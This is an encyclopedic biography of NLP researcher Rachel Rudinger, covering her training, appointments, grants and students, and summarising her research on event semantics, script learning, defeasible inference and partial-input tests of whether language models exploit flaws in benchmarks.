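# Rachel Rudinger: career and research in natural language processing

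## Education, posts and students, from Yale to tenure at Maryland

Rachel Rudinger is a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, College Park, where she has been an associate professor with tenure since summer 2026. She works in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science concerned with getting computers to work with human language. She studies everyday inferences, the conclusions a reader draws from a text that the text doesn't state. Some of her research is about how a machine could draw these conclusions. In much of her more recent work, she tests whether machines actually do so and studies the social stereotypes that can accompany those inferences.

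She gave an example in *Rudinger Brings Expertise in Natural Language Understanding to CLIP Lab* (2020), an article from UMIACS, one of the university's research institutes: "Pat dropped his glass and Chris went to retrieve the broom." Most people infer that the glass hit the floor and shattered, though the sentence states neither. Commonsense reasoning is inferring what is likely but unstated in an everyday situation.

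Natural language inference (NLI) turns judgments like this into a task. A system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or is left open. If the premise is the sentence about Pat, then "Pat dropped something" follows, "Chris stayed perfectly still" contradicts it, and "The glass was expensive" is open. "The glass broke" is also open, strictly speaking, but almost anyone would think it likely, and a good deal of Rudinger's research is about hypotheses of that sort.

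The terms "language model" and "benchmark" also come up constantly in her work. A language model is a system that has learned to predict text by training on a large body of it, and can then answer questions or write. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items for comparing systems, such as a few thousand premises and hypotheses with the right answers.

### Yale and Johns Hopkins

Rudinger graduated from Yale in 2013 with a BS in computer science. The fullest account of her training is in the acknowledgments and vita of her doctoral dissertation, *Decompositional Semantics for Events, Participants, and Scripts in Text* (2019). She writes there that her undergraduate research mentors deeply influenced her decision to do a PhD. Dana Angluin, Bob Frank and Brian Scassellati mentored her at Yale, and Lijun Yin and Michael Lewis hosted her at Binghamton University through a National Science Foundation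 (NSF) program that places undergraduates in research groups.

Rudinger worked with her remaining mentors, Hal Daumé III, Marine Carpuat, Alexander Fraser and Chris Quirk, at a summer workshop run by the Center for Language and Speech Processing at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. Daumé and Carpuat later became her colleagues at Maryland, and both have written papers with her since.

She did her graduate work at the same Johns Hopkins center, earning an MSE in 2016 and a PhD in 2019. Benjamin Van Durme was her advisor and the dissertation's primary reader. The secondary readers were Kyle Rawlins and Aaron Steven White, and she credits both with greatly influencing its direction. The dissertation is about how to represent the meaning of events in text and how a system might learn the usual order of events in a familiar situation, such as a restaurant meal. This topic belongs to both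 linguistics and engineering, and her later appointments have also spanned the two fields.

Early in her doctorate, she spent a semester as a visiting student at Saarland University in Saarbrücken, Germany, hosted by Vera Demberg and Manfred Pinkal. The visit contributed directly to her research on learning event sequences from text, the topic of the restaurant chapter in her thesis. She wrote a 2015 paper on the topic with Demberg, Pinkal, their Saarland colleague Ashutosh Modi, and Van Durme. She also attended a workshop at Charles University in Prague through the NSF program that supported her Saarland visit. Also during her PhD, she interned under Peter Clark at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (AI2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle.

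An NSF Graduate Research Fellowship supported Rudinger's dissertation, along with money from AI2, from a language technology center at Johns Hopkins, and from three programs of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder. She also held a doctoral fellowship from the Johns Hopkins engineering school. She was a teaching assistant for the university's artificial intelligence course and mentored computer science students from a nearby girls' high school.

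### Seattle, then Maryland

After her PhD, Rudinger returned to AI2 for a year as a postdoc in its Young Investigator program, a post she held jointly with the University of Washington. She started at Maryland as an assistant professor in fall 2020.

Rudinger knew people at Maryland before she joined. In her dissertation, she thanks a long list of researchers for professional advice during her last year at Johns Hopkins, including Daumé, Carpuat, Naomi Feldman, Philip Resnik and Jordan Boyd-Graber, all then on the Maryland faculty. The list also includes people from many other universities, so it may not show a special connection to Maryland. She said she chose Maryland for its "unusually strong" support for research on language and computation, its computer science and linguistics departments, its NLP group, and the practical help its research institutes give.

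Her post involves three different bodies, which are easy to confuse:

- The Department of Computer Science is her academic department. It belongs to the College of Computer, Mathematical, and Natural Sciences, and it is where she teaches and where her doctoral students take their degrees.
- The University of Maryland Institute for Advanced Computer Studies, or UMIACS, is a research institute that cuts across departments. Faculty hold appointments in it on top of their departmental posts, and it provides technical and administrative support. For Rudinger the main attraction was large-scale computing, which her research needs.
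- The Computational Linguistics and Information Processing (CLIP) Lab is the research group for language, and it sits within UMIACS. Its members include computer scientists and linguists. When Rudinger arrived its director was Feldman, a linguist, who told UMIACS that the appointment could be "a game-changer" for ties between computer science and the study of language on campus.

A speaker biography on Underline, a site that hosts recordings of conference talks, adds an appointment in linguistics.

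Rudinger was promoted six years after she arrived, about the normal length of the American tenure track. The University of Maryland's *45 Faculty Members Promoted in UMD’s College of Computer, Mathematical, and Natural Sciences*, dated July 1, 2026, lists her among fifteen people who became associate professors with tenure that summer, five of them in computer science. Carpuat, her mentor from the undergraduate workshop, became a full professor in the same round. Some older pages, including the department's own profile (University of Maryland, *Rachel Rudinger*) and the biography on Underline, still give her title as "assistant professor".

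### Grants and stated aims

Her largest individual award on record is an NSF CAREER grant, which she received in 2024. The competitive program is for early-career faculty, who are expected to combine research with teaching. According to University of Maryland's *Rachel Rudinger Receives NSF CAREER Award*, the grant (number 2339746) should come to just under $600,000 over five years. Rudinger is the principal investigator of the project, titled "Robust, Fair, and Culturally Aware Commonsense Reasoning in Natural Language". Part of the money supports her PhD students, and the project includes a new curriculum that draws on the research.

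Rudinger told the university that the failures of common sense in large language models (LLMs) are "real but difficult to measure", so one of her major objectives is to improve the science of evaluating them. In the long run, she wants language technology to have "nuanced and unprejudiced reasoning skills" and adapt to users from more cultures than it now serves.

In 2020 she instead emphasized that NLP systems still could not fill in the gaps as readers do with Pat's glass. Researchers had tried to supply the missing knowledge by writing rules, such as "If X is dropped, then likely X breaks." She objected that the rules were too coarse. A dropped object is less likely to break if it is rubber or lands on a soft carpet, and a system that applies the rule regardless will make mistakes that no person would. She was leading a project with colleagues at AI2 to make such reasoning more sensitive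 to context. She was also working with Johns Hopkins and the University of Rochester on KAIROS, a DARPA project about the structure of events in news articles.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT came into wide use between the two statements, which probably explains much of the shift. One example about a broom is enough to show that a system fails when it gets nothing right, but once it gets most examples right, finding its failures takes a carefully built test, and a badly built one can easily give the wrong answer.

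Rudinger's interest in fairness predates the grant and is related to her work on commonsense reasoning. An earlier UMIACS profile, *Rachel Rudinger*, lists among her interests how commonsense reasoning "can both lead to and help overcome social overgeneralization". For example, "dropped glasses break" and "nurses are women" are both generalizations about what is typical, and a system can learn either one from text in much the same way. The first is useful, but the second is a stereotype if the system applies it to a particular nurse. A system that can tell when a generalization doesn't apply to a particular case should also be better at not stereotyping people.

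The university's announcement of Rudinger's CAREER award mentions the spread of language models into education and mental health. In her remarks there, she discusses the technology's hazards in terms of evaluation, prejudice and cultural fit, and doesn't mention regulation or catastrophic risk.

Another grant reached negotiation but was cancelled before any money was awarded, according to Boyd-Graber's CV. The project was to run from 2024 to 2027, with Rudinger as principal investigator, Boyd-Graber as co-investigator and Johns Hopkins as a partner. The funder was IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The topic included nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion, so it was close to the center of Rudinger's interests.

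### Students and collaborators

Rudinger is listed as the advisor for Haozhe An's 2025 Maryland dissertation, *Uncovering, Understanding, and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, in which An looks for bias by changing the first names in a text and observing how a model's behavior changes. An's personal website lists six papers with Rudinger, the earliest from 2023.

Abhilasha Sancheti also names Rudinger as advisor, for a master's degree and a PhD with a thesis on understanding long documents through the people and things they mention. Sancheti enrolled in August 2019, a year before Rudinger reached Maryland, so the advising must have begun partway through. Daumé and Resnik were on the thesis committee, and the expected finishing date was December 2024. Shramay Palta started in 2021 and earned a master's degree under Rudinger in 2023 on the way to a doctorate. Palta studies commonsense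 reasoning and cultural bias, and wrote a small test set about food customs with Rudinger. Rudinger has also advised at least one undergraduate researcher, Atrey Desai, who studies computer science and linguistics and co-wrote one of the group's 2026 papers about benchmarks.

Rudinger and Boyd-Graber both advise Nishant Balepur, who began the PhD in August 2023. It is less clear whether Rudinger advises Neha Srikanth. Boyd-Graber lists Srikanth among the doctoral students whose committees he chairs or co-chairs, without mentioning Rudinger, but his entry for Balepur doesn't mention her either. Srikanth has worked with Rudinger a good deal, and in 2025 they published a paper on NLI with no other authors.

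Boyd-Graber, who researches question answering, is probably Rudinger's closest faculty collaborator of recent years. His CV lists at least eight papers with her from 2025 and 2026. Either Balepur or Srikanth is the first author of all eight, so the two professors seem to collaborate mostly through these students. Several of the papers are about flaws in multiple-choice tests for language models. Three of the eight date from 2026, the year Boyd-Graber left Maryland for Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

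Rudinger has worked with Daumé on how language models treat social groups and with Carpuat on adapting models to different cultures. Francis Ferraro, a collaborator from Johns Hopkins, has worked with her and Mollie Shichman on language models for disaster-response robots. Christabel Acquaye was the lead author of a test of everyday knowledge in Ghana and the United States, written with An and Rudinger. Connor Baumler worked with An, Sancheti and Rudinger on how models associate first names with occupations.

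## Early research on events, common sense and revisable inference

Before a system can conclude that Pat's glass broke, it has to work out from the text that Pat let go of a glass and that this really happened. It also has to know what usually happens next and what further information would change the conclusion. Rudinger worked on all of these problems between 2014 and 2020, first during her doctorate and then at AI2. Her dissertation covers single events before sequences, though she published some of the work on sequences first. Her models are long obsolete, and their scores now matter mostly for what they showed about the tasks.

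### Splitting up "agent" and "patient"

In "The cat ate the rat", a traditional analysis calls the cat the agent and the rat the patient. Several annotation schemes assign roles like these from a fixed list, which takes expertise. In one such scheme, Abstract Meaning Representation, trained experts spend several minutes on each sentence. In 1991 the linguist David Dowty suggested that the two roles are bundles of simpler properties. A typical agent acts on purpose and knows what it is doing, a typical patient changes state, and a participant can have some properties of each.

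Decompositional semantics describes meaning by many simple properties, each judged separately. Rudinger worked within Universal Decompositional Semantics (UDS), a framework that White and colleagues introduced in 2016. She used the cat and the rat to show how it handles roles:

| Question about the participant | Cat | Rat |
|---|---|---|
| Did it cause the eating? | yes | no |
| Did it choose to be involved? | yes | no |
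| Was it aware of being involved? | yes | yes |
| Did it exist as a physical object? | yes | yes |
| Did it still exist afterwards? | yes | no |
| Did it change during the event or by its end? | yes | yes |

The labels "agent" and "patient" would not show that the rat was as aware as the cat, or that both of them changed. People with no training in linguistics can answer questions about awareness and change, and researchers can add a new question without redoing the old ones.

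Rudinger also tested whether grammar alone was enough to work out a sentence's meaning. She wrote rules that turned a parse, the grammatical analysis of a sentence, into a logical formula. The rules got many sentences right, but if two sentences have the same parse and different meanings, no rule based only on the parse can tell them apart. UDS therefore uses grammar to identify which words refer to events and which refer to their participants, and human judgments for the rest. Her rules became the basis of PredPatt, the program that extracts these events and participants.

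In 2018 she and her colleagues published a neural model that predicts the properties, a task called semantic proto-role labeling. It reads the sentence with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which goes through the words one at a time and produces a vector, a list of numbers, for each word in its context. Theirs ran in both directions, so each vector reflected the words on either side. To judge the rat's part in the eating, the model joins the vectors for "ate" and "rat" into a single vector h and computes

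score(property) = W_property · g(W_shared · h)

where the W's are weights that the model learns in training and g is a simple nonlinear function. All the properties share one layer of weights, and each has a final layer of its own. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into the probability that the property holds.

The training data consisted of 9,738 pairs of an event and a participant from the *Wall Street Journal*, with 18 properties each. Systems were scored by F1, which is high only if a system finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. With all judgments pooled, the model scored 83.3, compared with 81.7 for the best earlier system. With every property counted equally, it scored 71.1, compared with 65.9. The second comparison is more informative because the earlier system had been weakest on some of the rarer properties. For example, F1 for the "location" property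 rose from 18.5 to 53.8.

These figures probably overstate the model's performance a little, since one trusted annotator had labeled the whole set. On a second set, made up of web text labeled by 24 annotators, the average correlation between predicted and human ratings was 0.53, compared with 0.71 on the newspaper text. Rudinger thought that the kind of text, the number of annotators and some filtering that made the newspaper set easier could all have contributed to the difference. By the time she submitted the dissertation, another team had beaten the model on most properties.

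A smaller experiment may have been more useful to anyone building such datasets. Rudinger cut the training labels for one property to 5% and trained the model on all the other properties as well. The model predicted the reduced property about as well as a model trained on half of that property's labels alone. She tried this on only two properties, but it suggested that annotators should cover more properties with fewer examples of each.

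### Whether the event happened

Event factuality prediction is the task of deciding, from a text's wording, whether an event it mentions took place. For example, "Jo didn't remember to leave" means that Jo stayed, while "Jo didn't remember leaving" means that Jo left. Negatives can also cancel out, so "no girl ate no dessert" implies that some dessert was eaten.

Rudinger, White and Van Durme collected judgments on more than 20,000 events in web text, which brought an existing dataset to 27,289 events and made it the largest of its kind. Two people judged whether each new event had happened and rated their confidence from 0 to 4. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −3 (certainly did not happen) to 3 (certainly did).

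They then compared an LSTM that read the sentence in word order with one that followed the branches of its parse. The word-order model did consistently better on its own, even though negation and verbs like "forget" affect an event through grammatical structure. Adding hand-made lists of verbs that imply or presuppose an event made little difference overall, perhaps because the model could learn the same thing from the judgments. In the training data, events after "manage to" averaged 2.78 and events after "hope to" averaged −2.49.

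The table gives the correlation between predictions and human judgments, where 1 would be perfect:

| Dataset | Labeled events | Best earlier result | Rudinger's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactBank | 9,761 | 0.71 | 0.857 |
| UW | 13,644 | 0.708 | 0.749 |
| MEANTIME | 1,395 | 0.47 | 0.613 |
| UDS-IH2 (the new set) | 27,289 | none | 0.771 |

Rudinger tested over forty variants, and a different one scored best on each dataset, so the margins somewhat overstate the improvement. A two-layer word-order model trained on one dataset at a time scored 0.826 on FactBank, still a large gain, but only 0.719 on UW. On the very small MEANTIME dataset, it scored 0.335, well below the earlier system. The improvement on MEANTIME came from training on several datasets together.

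She also looked at the 50 worst errors on the new data. In 16 of them the text contained a grammatical mistake, and in 13 the human annotation was wrong.

### Learning what usually comes next

A script is the usual sequence of events in a familiar situation. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson made the idea famous in the 1970s with the example of a restaurant, where a customer arrives, sits down, gets a menu, orders and waits for the food. They wrote their scripts by hand, which was too slow to cover much of everyday life. Script induction is the attempt to learn scripts from large collections of text.

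Rudinger followed a method that Nathanael Chambers and Dan Jurafsky introduced in 2008. A program uses coreference resolution (working out which words refer to the same person or thing) to find every mention of one person in a document. It then builds a chain by recording the verb that goes with each mention and whether the person is its subject or object. In "Pat studied for the exam and aced it. His teacher congratulated him," Pat's chain is *study* (subject), *ace* (subject), *congratulate* (object).

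With enough chains, the program can count which events turn up together. The original score was pointwise mutual information (PMI), which up to a constant is

PMI(a, b) = log [count(a with b) / (count(a) × count(b))]

The score is high when two events share a chain more often than their separate frequencies would predict. Researchers test the result with the narrative cloze test, in which they hide one event in a new chain and have the system rank every event in its vocabulary as a candidate for the gap. The closer the hidden event is to the top of the ranking, the better the result.

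In the work that grew out of her Saarland visit, Rudinger tried to learn the restaurant script from 143 stories on a blog called *Dinners from Hell*. The test counted only events that annotators had marked as relevant to restaurants. The best average rank for the hidden event was 272, compared with 298 for a baseline that ignores the story and lists events by frequency. None of the methods placed the right event in the top 50 more often than that baseline. One weakness of the chains was that they recorded verbs without their objects. In one story, the program extracted "had" from both "had so many pizzas" and "had room to eat". The stories are about dinners that went wrong, and Rudinger left open whether that affects what a system learns from them.

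Her other 2015 paper on scripts used a different method. Finding the missing item in a cloze test sequence is very close to predicting words with a language model, so she trained a simple neural language model on chains of events from 13 years of *New York Times* stories. It gave each possible next event a probability based on the two or four events before it. The average rank of the hidden event improved to 292, from 400 for the best earlier method, and the model also did better on every other measure.

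The best earlier method by average rank was again the frequency baseline. Ordinary PMI averaged 1,115, although the events it linked to eating (tasting, smelling, cooking, serving) look very much like parts of a script. PMI penalizes common events, which fill newspaper chains; "say" alone made up about an eighth of the events in them. Rudinger asked whether learning scripts was a special case of language modeling, or whether the cloze test was a bad test of scripts. Her results seem to support the second answer, since a system that ignores context shouldn't beat one that links eating with cooking on a good test of scripts.

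In her dissertation, Rudinger also tried to combine the two halves of her research. Using about 7,100 novels, she added factuality and the 18 role properties to each event in a chain. Accuracy in guessing the hidden verb rose only from 12.2% to 12.3%, and for most properties the model did no better than always giving the most common answer. The program followed the most-mentioned character in each passage, usually a person, so properties such as being created or destroyed would rarely apply to more than one event in a chain.

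By then the language model BERT had appeared, but Rudinger wrote in her conclusion that she thought explicit meaning representations were still necessary, partly for finding out what such models had missed. Later language models answer most questions of this kind directly from the text, so an explicit representation is now more useful for checking a model than as a required step.

Weber, Rudinger and Van Durme (2020), in *Causal Inference of Script Knowledge*, returned to the problem with the cloze test and objected to learning scripts from correlation at all. Suppose that people in a collection of stories often eat popcorn and cry, because both go with watching a sad movie. A system that relies on correlations will link popcorn to crying. Knowing the order of events doesn't help, since the popcorn may well come first. The objection applies equally to PMI and to the kind of language model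 Rudinger proposed in 2015.

They instead asked how the probability of crying changes if someone inserts popcorn into a story. In the notation of causal inference, they replaced p(crying | popcorn) with p(crying | do(popcorn)). To estimate it, they took 2,000 real contexts, set the preceding event to "eat popcorn" in each, predicted the next event and averaged the results. Most contexts have no sad movie in them, so the estimate doesn't attribute crying over sad movies to popcorn. Some relevant events never appear in the text, so crowd workers picked likely unstated ones from a list of candidates.

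People then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely one event was to follow or result from another. Pairs from the causal method averaged 49.7, compared with 36.0 for the language model and 34.9 for PMI. For the event before "fell", the causal method gave "tripped" and the language model gave "came", which made up 30% of the language model's answers. On longer chains, the causal method's lead over the language model was not statistically significant.

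Weber and colleagues also reran the cloze test, excluding the 200 most frequent events as answers. The language model had ranked the right event in its top 100 in 65.3% of cases, but this fell to 1.7%. The causal method rose from 5.6% to 8.2%, which is still low, but the language model's drop confirms how much of its success came from guessing common verbs.

Rudinger continued this interest through her work on DARPA's KAIROS (Knowledge-directed Artificial Intelligence Reasoning Over Schemas) program. A schema is much like a script. According to UMIACS, the project also covered events that a news article implies but doesn't state. She returned to scripts in a 2022 paper with Sancheti on what large language models learn about them. *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference* (2023) cites that paper.

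### From likely conclusions to revisable ones

A script covers only one kind of everyday inference. In 2017 Rudinger worked with Sheng Zhang and others on a more general task, ordinal commonsense inference, in which people use a five-point scale to rate how likely a conclusion is.

The conclusions were hard to collect. Text is an incomplete source because writers leave out obvious facts, such as that a person is breathing. Asking people to write conclusions brings in repetitive answers, telltale wording and stereotypes, which Rudinger was also studying at the time. So the researchers had a neural model write the conclusions and asked people only to rate them. They trained the model on pairs from the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) in which the hypothesis follows from the premise. They gave it either a whole sentence or a single word, hoping that a single word would bring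 out general knowledge. From "dustpan" it produced "a person is cleaning."

The ratings were "impossible" (1), "technically possible" (2), "plausible" (3), "likely" (4) and "very likely" (5). The conclusion that a baby asleep in a crib is sleeping got a 5. The conclusion that people are skydiving got two 1s and a 2 when the premise was two girls at a candlelit table. The model's erratic output helped because the dataset needed unlikely conclusions as well as likely ones.

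A fixed rating like this doesn't show how readers change their estimates as they learn more. Given only "Pat dropped his glass", the glass probably broke. Adding "Chris went to retrieve the broom" makes that almost certain. If Chris had instead picked the glass up and rinsed it, most readers would no longer think it broke. This is why Rudinger objects to fixed rules about dropped objects.

Philosophers call an inference defeasible if new information can weaken or overturn it. In the standard example, Tweety is a bird and so presumably flies, but learning that Tweety is a penguin overturns that inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, John Pollock distinguished information that gives a reason to believe the opposite from information that only casts doubt on the usual connection. Learning that a falling glass landed on a pile of laundry is an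 example of the second kind. It doesn't show that the glass survived, but the fall no longer makes it likely that the glass broke.

In *Thinking Like a Skeptic*, Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues (2020) applied this old idea to NLI and built a dataset for it, Defeasible NLI. Each item has a premise, a hypothesis and an update, which is a third sentence that must be consistent with the premise. An update is a weakener if it would make a person find the hypothesis less likely, and a strengthener if it would make them find it more likely.

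In one item, the premise is that two men and a dog are standing among rolling green hills, and the hypothesis is that the men are farmers, which the premise neither confirms nor rules out. "The men are studying a tour map" weakens the hypothesis because it suggests they are visitors, while "The dog is a sheep dog" strengthens it. Neither sentence is conclusive, since a farmer can read a map and a tourist can own a sheep dog.

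The hypotheses came from three existing collections. About 10,000 came from SNLI items whose premise left the hypothesis open, and another 24,000 came from ATOMIC, a collection of everyday causes and effects. Nearly 10,000 were statements of social norms without a premise, such as "It is good to respect your parents". Crowd workers wrote about 231,000 updates, under instructions not to contradict the premise or simply negate the hypothesis. Other workers then checked the updates without knowing the intended direction, and they recognized strengtheners more reliably (87–90%) than weakeners (69–85%).

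The easier of the two tasks was to label an update as a strengthener or a weakener. Rudinger and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to do this, and also tried it with parts of each item missing. The figures are percentages correct, and always giving the commoner answer would score about 50:

| Source of the hypotheses | Everything available | Without the premise | Update alone | People |
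|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 81.6 | 79.7 | 65.1 | 83.6 |
| ATOMIC | 78.3 | 77.7 | 65.2 | 78.2 |
| Social norms | 86.2 | no premise | 71.6 | 87.6 |

The model already performed about as well as people. But it also did far better than chance when given only the update, without the statement the update was supposed to strengthen or weaken, so the workers' wording must have revealed some of the answers. Removing the premise had little effect, but this is less of a concern. "Tweety is a penguin" implies that Tweety is a bird, and is enough by itself to cast doubt on whether Tweety flies.

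Writing an update was harder, and the researchers compared it to a skeptic coming up with objections instead of only recognizing them. The best model was the largest version of GPT-2, also from 2019. Human judges agreed that its updates had the intended effect 68% of the time for social norms, 64% for SNLI and 62% for ATOMIC. Updates written by people succeeded 78% to 87% of the time.

Some of the failures suggest that the models had trouble telling whether a sentence would strengthen or weaken an argument. For at least a third of the inputs, GPT-2's top five strengtheners and top five weakeners had a sentence in common. For BART, another model, this happened more than 96% of the time. The researchers didn't measure how many different objections a model could find to a single claim, an ability that a good skeptic would also need.

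Rudinger later worked with Brahman, Shwartz and colleagues on *Learning to Rationalize for Nonmonotonic Reasoning with Distant Supervision*, which studies models that write out reasons for such judgments. Her group later used Defeasible NLI to test whether models reason consistently.

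## Testing whether language models reason or exploit flaws in tests

RoBERTa could label many of the updates in Defeasible NLI correctly without seeing the claim they were meant to strengthen or weaken. The check that exposed this is a partial-input baseline, which Rudinger had helped to establish two years earlier. It works as follows:

1. The researcher picks a part of each test item that ought to be necessary, such as the premise in NLI or the question in a multiple-choice test, and deletes it.
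2. A model learns from what remains, either through ordinary training or from a few solved examples in its prompt.
3. The researcher compares its accuracy on new items with the majority baseline, which is the score from always giving the most common answer.

A model that sees only part of a test item and clearly beats the majority baseline must have found clues in that part. This result does not show whether a model that sees the whole item also depends on those clues, a question Rudinger's group has studied for several years.

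### NLI without the premise

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried this on ten NLI datasets. Rudinger and Van Durme were both on the team. Their neural network read only the hypothesis, and it beat the majority baseline on six of the ten. The table gives the percentage correct on some of them:

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only |
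|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | crowd workers | 34.3 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI | crowd workers | 35.5 | 55.5 |
| SPR | templates about semantic roles | 65.4 | 86.6 |
| JOCI | mostly a neural model | 57.3 | 62.6 |
| SICK | rules applied to existing sentences | 56.9 | 56.9 |

SNLI had the largest gap. Its premises are photo captions, which mostly describe people doing things, and workers had to write one hypothesis for each label. They could easily contradict a caption by writing that the person was asleep or that nobody was there. In the hypotheses the researchers counted, all 52 uses of "Nobody" and 88% of the 108 uses of "sleeping" were in contradictions. The hypotheses in JOCI, the dataset from Rudinger's 2017 work on ordinal inference, were much less predictive of their labels, perhaps partly because a model wrote them.

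Some of the clues were more legitimate because they came from the meanings of words. A model that knows what the words mean can guess that the SPR hypothesis "Experts were sentient" is true and that a campaign isn't sentient. Poliak and colleagues distinguished these clues from quirks of writing, but such items still don't test inference from a premise.

They recommended that anyone testing a model on SNLI or MultiNLI also report a hypothesis-only score. The method is still in use. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trains a hypothesis-only model in an attempt to make other models rely less on such clues.

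### Can ignore the premise, or does?

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argued that models trained on flawed datasets might still learn to reason, though some researchers suspected they couldn't. Similarly, a person who studied examples full of giveaways could use them to cheat when half of each example was hidden, but might still learn the task from the complete examples.

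To test this, they collected items that a simple model had answered correctly, either from the hypothesis or update alone or by counting words. They then rewrote the context to change the correct answer, leaving the sentence with the suspected clues unchanged. In one SNLI item, a girl walks an ox through a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the edited premise, she rides the ox across the Sahara, so the hypothesis now follows. A model that relies on the hypothesis alone will keep its old answer and get the new item wrong.

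They made 600 of these items, half from SNLI and half from Defeasible NLI. RoBERTa, trained on the original flawed data, got about 73% of the SNLI items and 75% of the others right. A word-counting model that saw the full text got 16% and 24%. RoBERTa did much worse on one kind of edit, scoring 42% when the edit changed a hypothesis from undetermined to one that followed from the premise. It had scored 91% on ordinary SNLI items, so the clues may still have lowered its accuracy on the edited ones. But a model that ignored context could not have done nearly this well.

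The 2022 experiment covered one model and two datasets, with edits made by hand. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated the test by swapping in a premise from an unrelated item and checking whether the model changed its answer. Across ten datasets and four tasks, they found that some models relied on clues in only part of the input, and that this depended mainly on the data. GPT-3 became less attentive as they gave it more solved examples, even though its test accuracy rose. The 2022 result shows that a model trained on flawed data does not necessarily ignore context, but researchers still have to check each new case.

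### Multiple choice without the question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) made the same argument about multiple-choice tests, which had become a standard way to compare large language models. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, they gave four models only the answer options from three benchmarks. The models significantly beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations. LLaMA-2 scored 58.5% on HellaSwag, a test of how everyday situations continue, 33 points above the baseline.

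The models didn't seem to have memorized the answers. They did little better than the baseline when the researchers gave them the question with four identical or blank options, so that a model could identify the right letter only if it had memorized the test. Judging each option separately explained only part of the result. Models did better on a science test (ARC) and a test of many academic subjects (MMLU) when they were given the options together, so they were probably comparing them.

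The models may also have been inferring the missing question. The researchers asked LLaMA-2 to guess the question from the options and then answer its own guess. In 42% of the 43 science items they examined, where this led to the right answer and the guessed question was answerable, the guess meant the same as the real question. The sample is small, but inferring a question from its answer options takes some reasoning, so it would be odd to count it as cheating.

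Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, then asked whether shortcuts explained which models ranked highest. They searched six commonsense datasets for pairs of questions where the right answer to each was a wrong option for the other. For example, two questions might both have "the sun" and "the rain" as their only options, with "the sun" correct for one and "the rain" correct for the other. A model that ignores the questions can't do better than chance on such pairs.

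Their search produced 820 questions. They ranked 12 models on these and on the original data, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders are identical. Tau was 0.88 or 0.91, depending on the number of solved examples in the prompt. No model fell sharply, so shortcuts were not the main reason for any model's rank. The original scores could still be too high, because a shortcut that helped every model about equally would raise all the scores without changing the order.

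### Rewording a problem and taking it apart

A model that uses the whole item may also still depend on its particular wording. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) measured this in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* using paraphrastic consistency (P_C), the probability that a model gets two paraphrases of the same problem either both right or both wrong.

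Suppose that a model gets a proportion θ of one problem's paraphrases right. If we pick two at random, it is right on both with probability θ² and wrong on both with probability (1 − θ)². Averaging over all problems (written E) gives

P_C = E[θ² + (1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)]

A result that is right with probability θ and otherwise wrong has variance θ(1 − θ). The problem stays the same within each set of paraphrases, so E[θ(1 − θ)] is the variance that comes from wording. Call it V. Rearranging gives V = (1 − P_C)/2. If the model's overall accuracy is A, the total variance in correctness is A(1 − A), and the share due to wording is

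V / [A(1 − A)] = (1 − P_C) / [2A(1 − A)]

The paper's lower limit for consistency is 1 − 2A(1 − A), where A is accuracy. A model reaches this limit when wording accounts for all the variance. A model with 80% accuracy has a consistency of 0.68 if it gets four in five paraphrases of every problem right, and 1 if it gets every paraphrase of 80% of the problems right and none of the rest.

On the SNLI part of Defeasible NLI, RoBERTa had an accuracy of 0.846 and a consistency of 0.901. The variance due to wording, V, is (1 − 0.901)/2 = 0.0495, which is about 38% of the total variance of 0.846 × 0.154 = 0.130. The other 62% comes from some problems being harder than others. These are shares of variance, so better wording would not necessarily remove 38% of the errors.

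The measurements came from ParaNlu, a collection of 7,782 paraphrases that people wrote for 1,000 problems. Three quarters of the problems were from Defeasible NLI, and the rest asked which explanation of two events was more likely. A paraphrase could add small details if the reasoning stayed the same, so "The man saved 10% with a coupon" could replace "The man got a discount". On three of the four parts of the collection, RoBERTa was less consistent on the human-written paraphrases than on machine-written ones, which stayed closer to the original wording.

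No model had both high accuracy and high consistency. Consistency means little by itself, since a word-counting model was 100% consistent but 52% accurate on the explanation problems, as it would be if it always gave the same answer.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, tested a different kind of consistency by breaking hypotheses into "atoms", each stating a single fact. If the premise is that a father and daughter are riding a lawn mower, the hypothesis "two men cut grass by hand" contradicts it. The atom "There are two people" follows from the premise, but "There are two people who are men" contradicts it. The researchers checked whether a model's judgments of the atoms fitted its judgment of the whole:

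- If the hypothesis follows from the premise, every atom must follow.
- If it contradicts the premise, at least one atom must contradict it.
- If it is open, at least one atom must be open and none may contradict the premise.

GPT-4o-mini labeled 89.8% of the full hypotheses correctly, but its answers followed these rules only 84.0% of the time. GPT-4o was slightly less accurate (88.5%) but more consistent (87.9%). All six models were less consistent on items they got wrong, so a conflict between a model's answers about the full hypothesis and its parts can indicate that an answer is unreliable.

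The second rule is a little too strict. If Pat broke just one of two glasses, then "Pat broke the red glass and the blue glass" is a contradiction, although neither half alone can be judged true or false. Such cases are probably rare in hypotheses about photos. A bigger problem is that the result depends on how finely one splits a sentence. *Atomic-SNLI* (2026) used another splitting method and found only one atom in 89.2% of SNLI's test hypotheses. For a hypothesis with one atom, the consistency check nearly repeats the original question.

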